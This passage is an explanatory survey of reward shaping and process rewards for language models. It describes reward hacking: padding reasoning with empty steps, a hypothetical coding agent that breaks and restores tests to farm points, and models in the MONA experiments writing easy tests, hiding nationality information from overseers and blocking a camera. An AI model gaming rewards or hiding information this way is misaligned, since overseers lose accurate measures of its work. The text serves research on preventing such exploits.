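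The designer can prevent the problem by subtracting the largest g in each state from every g in that state, so that the best action gets zero. This removed the difference between the two methods in all 90 gridworlds. Knox and colleagues still advise against it, because the subtraction could change the best policy if people's preferences reflect total reward.

They suggest continuing clips after the task has ended. A three-step clip in which Fido enters the house on his first step would then show him sitting inside for two more steps, each counting as zero. The constant now adds c to this clip but 3c to one in which he walks for all three steps, so it no longer cancels. In tests on 30 gridworlds, this brought the largest g in each state closer to zero, but not all the way, and greatly helped agents that maximised the sum. Knox and colleagues warn that a bias towards or against finishing often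 remains.

After 100,000 noise-free comparisons, Q-learning was also faster with the learned function g than with the task's real rewards, as one would expect if g resembles the advantage.

Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to chat models such as ChatGPT, whose developers treated each reply as a separate task, even in a long conversation, which amounts to setting γ to 0. That choice is odd if the function fitted to people's preferences is a reward, since a reply affects the rest of the conversation, but it makes sense if the function is an advantage. This may explain why the method works as well as it does, though its success doesn't show that people judge replies by regret.

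### Potentials for actions as well as states

A designer who has advice about particular actions, but no reliable V∗, might try to put the advice into the potential. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed this in 2003. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, give the shaping reward as

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the agent's next action. The terms cancel along a path as before and leave −Φ(s, a) for the first state and action. With a potential for states alone, this remainder was the same for every action the agent could choose. Now it differs between actions, so

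Q′∗(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

Suppose the owner advises Fido to enter the house from D by giving that move a potential of 1 and all other moves a potential of 0.

| Move from D | Q∗ | Learned value Q′∗ | Q′∗ + Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, into the house | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Left, back to C | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Down, into the flowers | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.19 |

If Fido picked the move with the largest learned value, good advice would send him away from the house, so the program has to add Φ(s, a) back to the learned values whenever it chooses an action. The advice then works like an initial guess in the table, just as a potential for states does, and the task's own rewards gradually correct it.

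#### Converting any reward into a potential

Writing advice as a potential can be hard, and a designer may simply want to reward certain moves. The 2015 paper by Harutyunyan and colleagues offered a way to convert any such bonus into a potential. If X(s, a) is the bonus she wants to give, she needs a potential for which the average of γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals X(s, a). This means that

Φ(s, a) = −X(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)]

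This is the equation for an action value with −X as the reward, so an agent can learn Φ alongside Q and in the same way. The tables for Φ and Q both start at zero. Harutyunyan and colleagues believed that the agent only had to add back the initial potential when choosing actions, and that it could ignore this correction because the initial potential was zero.

Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the mistake. The program has to add back the current potential, Φₜ(s, a), not the one from the start of training. The original proof is correct only for the agent's first action.

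Suppose Fido's owner takes a biscuit worth 1 for each step up the path and converts it into a shaping reward. Once Φ has settled, the shaping reward for each move equals the biscuit on average. If the program adds nothing back, Fido is collecting the original biscuits again and has the same reason to pace.

The tests in the 2015 paper used only helpful advice. On the 20-by-20 grid, for example, the agent received a bonus for every move right or down, towards the goal in the far corner. This bonus creates a positive reward cycle, since the agent can go right, left and right again. But when Behboudian and colleagues repeated the test, agents with this advice still learned to reach the goal faster than agents without it, as in the original paper.

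The failure appeared on a two-by-two grid with γ = 0.3 and a reward of 1 at the goal. The advice gave a bonus of 1 for moving away from the goal. An agent next to the goal could therefore get 1 for entering, which ended the episode, or 1 for moving away, with the chance of more later. Agents that used the original conversion never learned the best route, even with more exploration, but those that added back the current potential did.

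The corrected version learned more slowly with *good* advice than an agent with no advice. Suppose that Φ and Q′ start at zero, the learning rate for Φ is 0.1, and Fido takes a step with a bonus of 1. His potential for that step falls to −0.1. The shaping reward is zero, because it uses the old potential, so Q′ doesn't change. The program then adds the new potential back, which gives the step a value of −0.1, so the advised move now looks worse than the moves he has not yet tried.

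#### Fading out the advice

Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed to leave the reward alone and let the advice influence only the agent's choice of action. Their method, *policy-invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), learns Q from the task's rewards and Φ from the advice. It then picks the action with the largest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Φ is the value of −X, so subtracting it favours actions with a high total bonus. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on, the agent learns the task without the advice, so with enough further training, even bad advice cannot change the final policy.

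On the two-by-two grid, agents with PIES found the best route with both good and bad advice. On the larger grid and in Cart Pole, agents with PIES and good advice learned faster than agents without advice. But the researchers chose how quickly to fade the advice in each test by trying several rates. On the small grid, it worked best to fade bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. A designer who doesn't know whether her advice is good can't set the rate this way. A dog with a strong bonus for pacing may also keep pacing until the bonus's weight gets small enough.

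### Correcting only the harmful bonuses

PIES eventually removes the whole bonus, including any harmless part. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ADOPS, a method meant to keep the harmless part. It separates task return, with values Q_E and V_E, from bonus return, with value V_I. In the ideal version, V_E is the best possible task return, and V_I is the largest bonus return the agent can get while still acting optimally on the task.

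Suppose an action is worse than the best one when only the task counts. It must remain worse when the bonus F counts too:

Q_E(s, a) + F + γV_I(s′) < V_E(s) + V_I(s)

If this is false, ADOPS lowers the bonus just enough to make it true. If an action is among the best for the task but the bonuses make it look worse than another, ADOPS raises its bonus until the two look equally good. It leaves all other bonuses unchanged.

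With the simpler task rewards and γ = 0.9, biscuits worth 0.05 for each step up the path did not change Fido's best route, and ADOPS leaves them unchanged on the path. Biscuits worth 0.25 made him turn back at the doorstep. Going back to C has a task value of 0.81 and lets him collect another biscuit on the next step, worth 0.225 after discounting, for a total of 1.035, compared with 1 for entering the house. ADOPS therefore penalises the step back by just over 0.035. The only other change to moves between path tiles is a penalty of less than 0.01 for going from C to B.

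Potential-based shaping could not produce these rewards, because the total bonus still depends on where Fido goes. The loop between C and D remains a positive reward cycle, but pacing there forever is now worth slightly less than going in.

The difference may be too small for a real learner to detect. From D, pacing earns almost 1 with the corrected biscuits, nearly the same as entering the house, but it earns nothing on the original task. ADOPS guarantees only that the best actions stay best, whereas potential-based shaping with a potential for states also preserves near-optimal policies.

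Nobody knows the best possible returns in advance, so the practical version of ADOPS instead uses estimates for the agent's current policy. These come from two learned value functions, one for the task's rewards and one for the bonuses. The proof that this version preserves the best policies assumes that the values are exact and that training ends only in a *stable* policy, roughly one where changing one action in one state can't produce a clearly better policy under the combined rewards. Early in training, when the agent has seen little of the task, the estimates can be far off.

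#### Montezuma's Revenge

Forbes and colleagues tested ADOPS on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent rarely finds a reward by chance. All the agents received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, calculated using Random Network Distillation (RND). This bonus helps an agent explore but can also attract the agent to dangerous places.

Earlier methods that preserve the best policy did worse than the plain RND bonus. One of them lets the agent collect bonuses throughout an episode and takes them all back on the last step. Because of discounting, the final deduction has to be much larger than the bonus. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 1,000-step episode requires a deduction of about 23,000 at the end. Agents trained this way never scored. Taking each bonus back one step later worked better, but still did significantly worse than plain RND.

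PIES did well at first, but its score fell as its bonus approached zero halfway through training, and the score never recovered. Its final score was below that of plain RND, although the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.059).

All three versions of ADOPS scored higher on average than plain RND and significantly higher than PIES, but only one, ADOPES, was significantly better than plain RND (p = 0.038). ADOPES starts with the uncorrected bonus and phases in the corrections as the value estimates improve, so the guarantee holds only at the end of training. With three versions and 20 runs of each, a p-value of 0.038 is modest evidence.

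A higher score in this game also doesn't show that ADOPS preserved the best policy, because nobody compared the agents with an optimal player. The experiment shows that correcting a bonus can work better than removing it when an agent still needs the bonus to explore. It doesn't test how well the guarantee holds when the value estimates are wrong.

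## Step-by-step rewards in the training of language models

A language model being trained to solve mathematics problems may write several pages before it gives an answer. A reward for the right answer does not show which steps helped, so many researchers have also tried rewarding the steps.

A *process reward model* scores each step of a language model's reasoning. An *outcome reward model* scores only the complete response, and a *verifiable reward* comes from a program that checks the final answer against a known one. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to label the training data for a process reward model. People can check each step by hand, as they did for PRM800K, a dataset of marked solutions to mathematics problems. A program can produce the labels, or people can label a small set that a program then expands.

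Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, labelled solution steps automatically. They had a language model finish the problem eight times from each step, and labelled the step correct if at least one attempt reached the right answer. This test is generous, because a model that succeeds from a given point 30 per cent of the time will succeed at least once in eight attempts 94 per cent of the time. A sentence that only restates the problem doesn't change these odds, so it will probably get the same label as the good step before it.

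Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, distinguish scores for whether a step is correct from scores for how likely it is to lead to the right answer. A sentence that adds nothing to the solution can score well on both, because it can be true and leave the chance of reaching the right answer unchanged.

This does little harm when a process reward model is only used to choose between finished solutions, usually by comparing their lowest step scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems, with solutions from a model that got 42.4 per cent right in a single attempt. Taking the most common answer among 1,024 attempts raised this to 57.4 per cent, and using their process reward model to choose the solution raised it to 62.6 per cent. It becomes harmful when a trainer adds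 up the step scores and has the language model maximise the total.

### Paying for every step

Suppose a problem needs three steps and the process reward model gives each a score of 0.9, for a total of 2.7. If the language model adds ten empty sentences that also score 0.9 each, the total rises to 11.7.

If the right answer is worth 5, the weight that Gao and colleagues gave it, six empty sentences earn more than a right answer does. The short correct solution earns 7.7, while the padded solution earns 11.7 even if its answer is wrong.

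Gao and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with PPO. Before training, it solved 24.9 per cent of the MATH test problems. Training with a reward only for right answers raised this to 30.6 per cent. When they added the step scores, accuracy was 11.2 per cent after the first of five passes through the training questions and later fell further.

In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of a sequence. It wrote very short steps, such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98 without solving anything. It then wrote steps consisting of one word or an emoji. The emoji scored only 0.20, but any score above zero adds to the total, which reached 146.

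The problem also occurs in larger models. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using the scores of an ordinary process reward model as the reward. The reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the responses became long and extremely repetitive.

### Text that never returns to the same state

Padding isn't a positive reward cycle by the usual definition, though it resembles one, because the model can never return to an earlier state. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a Markov decision process in which the state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. Each action appends a *token*, which is a word or part of a word, so the text only gets longer.

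An empty sentence changes the text but doesn't advance the solution. If we treat all texts with the same progress on the problem as one state, each empty sentence is a loop from that state back to itself, with a reward of 0.9. The language model is then in much the same position as Fido pacing on the path, and the maximum response length is its time limit.

The full texts form a tree, because there is only one way to reach each of them from the prompt. This has a surprising consequence for shaping. Yang and colleagues note that γ is usually 1 for language models, since every response has a finite length. Let Φ(s) be the sum of all the step rewards on the way from the prompt to the text s. The reward F for the next step, from s to s′, is then

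F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

So every step reward on the tree is a difference of potentials. Many rewards in Fido's yard could not take this form because two routes to the same tile might have different totals, whereas a tree has only one route from the root to each node.

Process rewards are therefore potential-based shaping when γ is 1, but this is not evidence that they are safe, because the same is true of a reward of 0.9 for every empty sentence. The guarantee fails because a final state must have a potential of zero, and here the final potential is the total step reward the model has collected. To restore the guarantee, the trainer would have to subtract that total on the last step (2.7 for the short solution and 11.7 for the padded one), leaving only the reward for each answer.

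Taking the sum back removes most of the reason for having step scores, though. According to Yang and colleagues, nearly all methods for language models credit a step with the rewards that the model actually collects after it. If C is the reward for the final answer, the rewards still to come after text s now add up to

C − Φ(s)

The second term is the same however the model continues from s, so on average it can't affect which continuation the training favours. It only changes how noisy the estimates are. The noise would be low if Φ(s) were the chance of reaching the right answer from s, but a running total of step scores is a poor estimate of that chance. If a method uses just one total for each response, the step scores cancel out completely.

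Researchers who want step scores to influence training have therefore mostly looked for other ways to combine them.

### Clipping and subtracting

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, *Clip*, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

reward = min(score − η, 0)

With η = 0.8, a step that scores 0.9 gets a reward of 0 and a step that scores 0.5 gets −0.3. Padding a solution with extra steps cannot raise the total reward, because no step's reward is above zero. For the same reason, Fido could not gain by going in a loop when his owner gave zero for the right move and less for any other.

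The second remedy, *Delta*, subtracts the next step's score from each step's own score. The last step gets no process reward, and the step before it keeps its full score. For a solution with four steps and scores p₁ to p₄, the rewards are

p₁ − p₂, p₂ − p₃, p₃, 0

These process rewards add up to p₁, however many steps the model inserts. Starting from any later step except the last, the remaining process rewards add up to that step's score. The learner therefore credits the step with its own score and the reward for the final answer, but not with the scores of later steps. It treats the step scores as a learner with γ = 0 would, but still takes the final answer into account.

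The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on MATH after training with each reward. The model always picks the most likely next token in the first column of figures, and picks tokens at random according to their probabilities in the second.

| Reward | Most likely tokens (per cent) | Random sampling (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Right answers only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
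| Plus step scores (after one pass) | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Plus step scores with Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Plus step scores with Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Plus step scores with both | 31.44 | 28.20 |

Both remedies prevented the collapse, but adding step scores to a reward for correct answers then improved results only slightly. The largest gain was 0.86 points when the model always chose the most likely next token and 1.35 points when it used random sampling.

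Gao and colleagues also padded correct solutions by adding nonsense at the end or repeating a step in the middle. Under the plain sum, the padded versions received far more reward than the originals. A fixed penalty per step did not solve this. The penalty has to exceed the score of an empty step, and a penalty that large would also discourage useful steps. Clip and Delta both limited the reward for the padded versions.

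### The weakest step

Cheng and colleagues noticed that researchers judge finished solutions by their worst step but train models on the sum of all steps' scores. Their method, *min-form credit assignment*, uses the worst step in training too. Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and any later step gets a return of zero.

To avoid rewriting the training software, they keep the sum but first multiply each score rᵢ by a weight:

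weight of step i = e^(−rᵢ/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T))

The weights add up to 1, and the lowest scores get the largest weights. As T approaches zero, the weighted sum approaches the lowest score. In the example, the weighted sum is 0.9 whether there are three steps or thirteen, as long as each step scores 0.9.

Cheng and colleagues used T = 0.1, which leaves the model a small incentive to pad its answer with empty steps. Suppose the three useful steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. Their weighted sum is about 0.51. Adding ten empty steps that score 0.9 each raises the sum to 0.57, and adding a hundred raises it to 0.76. But the sum can't exceed the highest step score, so the model can't gain without limit by padding.

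They tested the method on three Qwen models, with a process reward model trained on PRM800K. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on the plain sum collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps and the average reached 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 from a reward for right answers alone. Training with process rewards needed about 30 per cent as many steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks.

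With process rewards alone, the model still began to exploit them at training step 270. It learned to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The process reward model scores a response from left to right without information about whether more text will follow, so it gives a harmless opening a high score. The minimum-based return favors these replies because they contain no difficult steps that could lower it. The reported average comes from the best saved version of the model, which would be hard to identify without the correct answers.

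Adding known answers for a tenth of the training problems prevented this failure and raised the average to 53.3. Most of the improvement over right answers alone came from AMC23, a set of only 40 problems, where the score was 82.5 per cent instead of 60. Without AMC23, the mixture averages 46.0 and right answers alone average 45.3. The mixture also did better on the other two models, and for Qwen2.5-7B the gains were spread more evenly across the benchmarks.

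How the trainer compares responses matters too. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step reward of the other responses from each step's reward. This penalised responses with more steps, and the model learned to put its entire response into a single step, so the process reward model could no longer judge the reasoning step by step.

### Paying for progress

Another approach is to change what a step score measures. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward a step for how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer. They estimate this chance by having a separate model, the *prover*, finish the solution from different points. If V(s) is the prover's chance of success from text s, the reward for a step is

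V(s′) − V(s)

Each step's reward is its advantage under the prover's policy, which is the change in the prover's chance of reaching the right answer. If that chance rises from 0.3 to 0.5, then to 0.7, and finally to 1 when the language model gives the right answer, the three steps earn 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. An empty sentence leaves the chance unchanged and earns nothing.

If the values are exact, the trainer doesn't need to subtract this potential at the end. V is 1 after a right answer and 0 after a wrong one, so the rewards for a response add up to its correctness minus V at the prompt. The language model can't influence V at the prompt, so it maximises the total by getting the answer right.

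The prover must be neither too strong nor too weak. If it solves the problem from any starting point, or never solves it, every step earns zero. Setlur and colleagues found that even a prover weaker than the model in training could help. In their reinforcement learning tests, the method used five to six times fewer samples than training with an outcome reward model, and its accuracy was more than 6 per cent higher.

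The trainer must also penalize drops in the chance of success, or she repeats the mistake that made the simulated bicycle ride in circles. If she rewards only increases, the language model can write an error that lowers the chance from 0.7 to 0.3, correct it to bring the chance back to 0.7, and receive a reward of 0.4. It can repeat this cycle as often as the length limit allows.

#### A chance of going wrong at each step

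Zhang and colleagues derive their step rewards from a potential. Their *conditional reward model* estimates h(t), the chance that the reasoning goes wrong at step t if it was still sound before. The chance that it is still sound after t steps is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

They use log S(t) as the potential. With γ = 1, the reward for step t is then

log S(t) − log S(t − 1) = log(1 − h(t))

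They cite the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell in support, but the theorem doesn't cover this use because the final state keeps the potential log S(T), where T is the number of steps. If the trainer subtracted this potential at the end, every response would earn a total of zero in the experiments without a reward for right answers. The language model is maximising log S(T), the reward model's estimate of whether the whole solution is sound, so the quality of the resulting policy depends on the quality of that estimate.

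The method does discourage padding, but for a different reason. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so an extra step can never raise the total. If each step has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, adding ten empty steps to a three-step response lowers the total from −0.32 to −1.37. If the reward model scores the empty steps as harmless, the total stays the same. As with the minimum, a response that stops early has fewer chances to lose reward, so the reward model must score a missing answer as an error.

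The table compares the methods on the three-step example and on a version in which the third step scores 0.5. For the conditional reward model, each score is taken as 1 − h. The table also includes a plain average of the scores. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses an average instead of a sum when training its process reward model, to reduce reward hacking.

| Method | Scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | With ten empty steps | Scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | With ten empty steps |
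|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.70 | 11.70 | 2.30 | 11.30 |
| Clip (η = 0.8) | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Delta | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Exact minimum | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Conditional reward | −0.32 | −1.37 | −0.90 | −1.96 |

An average removes the reward for length as such, but the language model can still hide a weak step among many easy ones.

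In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on conditional rewards alone did not become repetitive, and its accuracy continued to improve. It scored 77.8 per cent on the 500 problems of MATH500, compared with 71.6 per cent for training on an ordinary process reward model and 76.2 per cent for training on right answers alone. The differences look larger on AIME24, where the scores were 43.3, 10.0 and 30.0 per cent in the same order, but that test has only 30 problems. Adding a reward for right answers to the conditional rewards lowered the AIME24 score to 33.3 per cent, a difference of three problems, but raised the scores on the other five benchmarks.

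Labels for the first wrong step improved the conditional reward model's accuracy. In a separate test, the model chose the solution it scored highest out of 128 for each MATH500 problem. Its choices were right 38.2 per cent of the time without any such labels, 47.6 per cent with a tenth of them, and 56.6 per cent with all of them.

### Are step rewards easier to exploit?

Researchers disagree about whether process rewards make reward hacking more or less likely. Wu and colleagues list preventing it as a benefit of intermediate rewards. Liu and colleagues conclude from their survey that outcome rewards can work better in reinforcement learning, and that process reward models may be severely hacked because their scores are noisier.

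The two claims partly concern different exploits. A program that checks only the final answer will reward a model that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists this among the common forms of reward hacking, along with meaningless repetition, too few steps, and reasoning that never solves the problem. A good process reward model could penalise the faulty steps, but step scores can still encourage repetition.

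A checker that wrongly accepts an answer gives the model one undeserved reward per response, but if the trainer sums step scores, the model can also collect one at every step. If each step is scored 0.1 too high, the model gains an extra 10 over a hundred steps, twice the reward Gao and colleagues gave for a right answer.

Checking the answer isn't a complete defence. In one run, Cheng and colleagues combined answer checking with doubled process rewards. At step 361, some long and highly repetitive responses began to pass the answer check, and training collapsed within five steps. The process reward model didn't penalise the repetition, apparently because its training data contained no examples of it. When the researchers gave such responses zero reward, the model learned to repeat itself in ways that their repetition measure missed.

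Process rewards may also fail when the model does not exploit them. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying several ways to divide the text into steps, and taking scores from a language model acting as judge, from rules that checked intermediate values, and from measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these helped on either of two datasets, with models of three sizes. Even when a score seemed plausible, it was specific to one kind of task, such as linear algebra or logical inference.

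The Chinese company DeepSeek reached a similar view while developing its reasoning model R1. Cheng and colleagues note that the company's 2025 report lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. In 2026, Yang and colleagues still described a reward of zero for every intermediate step as typical.

### Agents that use tools

A language model that edits files, searches the web or operates a computer acts on something outside its own text. The transcript still never returns to exactly an earlier state, but the files can.

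Suppose a coding agent starts with five failing tests, can fix each with one edit, and gets 1 point whenever a test changes from failing to passing. After fixing them all, it can delete a line so that one test fails, then restore the line to earn another point. With a limit of 40 tool calls, it can use 5 to fix the tests, 34 to delete and restore the line 17 times, and the last to submit its work. It earns 22 points instead of 5 for the same program.

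The positive reward cycle here is obvious if the trainer treats only the files as the state, though she would find no cycle if she treated the whole transcript as the state. She can remove the cycle by using the number of passing tests as a potential, so that the agent loses a point when it breaks a test. The total reward is then the number of passing tests at the end minus the number at the start, which makes the reward *loop-neutral* in the sense used in the study of visual agents described earlier.

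A developer who wants the program to pass tests doesn't have to subtract the final potential, because without that subtraction the total reward measures the result. But the agent must not be able to change the tests. If it can delete difficult tests and write easy ones, the potential no longer measures the quality of the program.

Rewards for using tools correctly are harder to fix in this way. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.1 for every valid search, to encourage it to look things up. It can then collect rewards by repeating the same search without learning anything new. Rewarding each search phrase only once removes the incentive to repeat it exactly, but the agent can change one word and collect the reward again. Two states should count as the same if the agent has found out the same information in both, but that is difficult to measure.

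Zheng and colleagues' survey covers process reward models for web navigation and for agents that operate graphical interfaces. It also describes ProgRM, a method that bases rewards on how much of the task is complete. Such a measure avoids positive reward cycles only if it falls when the agent undoes its work and the trainer rewards changes in it rather than its current level.

### Approval without look-ahead

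All these methods still let rewards for later steps affect earlier ones, at least through the final answer. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains the agent on each action's own reward and doesn't count rewards from later actions. Each action's reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action is likely to be later.

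In effect, the agent has γ = 0, so, like TAMER, it has nothing to gain from a loop, and the overseer looks ahead for it. The overseer still has to tell useful actions from empty ones, because if both get a reward of 0.9, the agent has no reason to choose the useful one.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded for passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. In the second, a language model processed loan applications in two steps, with a reward biased by the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training taught it to hide information about nationality in the text it passed from the first step to the second.

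In the third setting, an agent pushed boxes into a hole on a small grid. The designers wanted it to deliver only one box, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with a box so that it could deliver more and collect extra reward. In all three settings, MONA prevented the multi-step exploit without requiring the overseer to detect it.

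The two language model tasks had only two steps each, so they are weak evidence about an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls. MONA also does not prevent exploits that fit into a single action. For example, if one action is a complete response and the trainer sums the step scores within it, the model can still pad the response with extra steps.

MONA limits the agent's capability because the agent cannot discover a good long-term plan by trial and error unless the overseer sees the value of its first steps. In the grid and the coding task, ordinary training found strategies that earned more reward but were bad, and MONA prevented them. In another task, MONA might also prevent good strategies that no human had thought of, like the side door that Fido's owner hadn't noticed.

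An overseer can recover some of this capability by learning from results. But if she approves any opening move that has led to high reward in the past, she is passing later rewards back to earlier actions herself, and the agent in the grid could again learn to block the camera.
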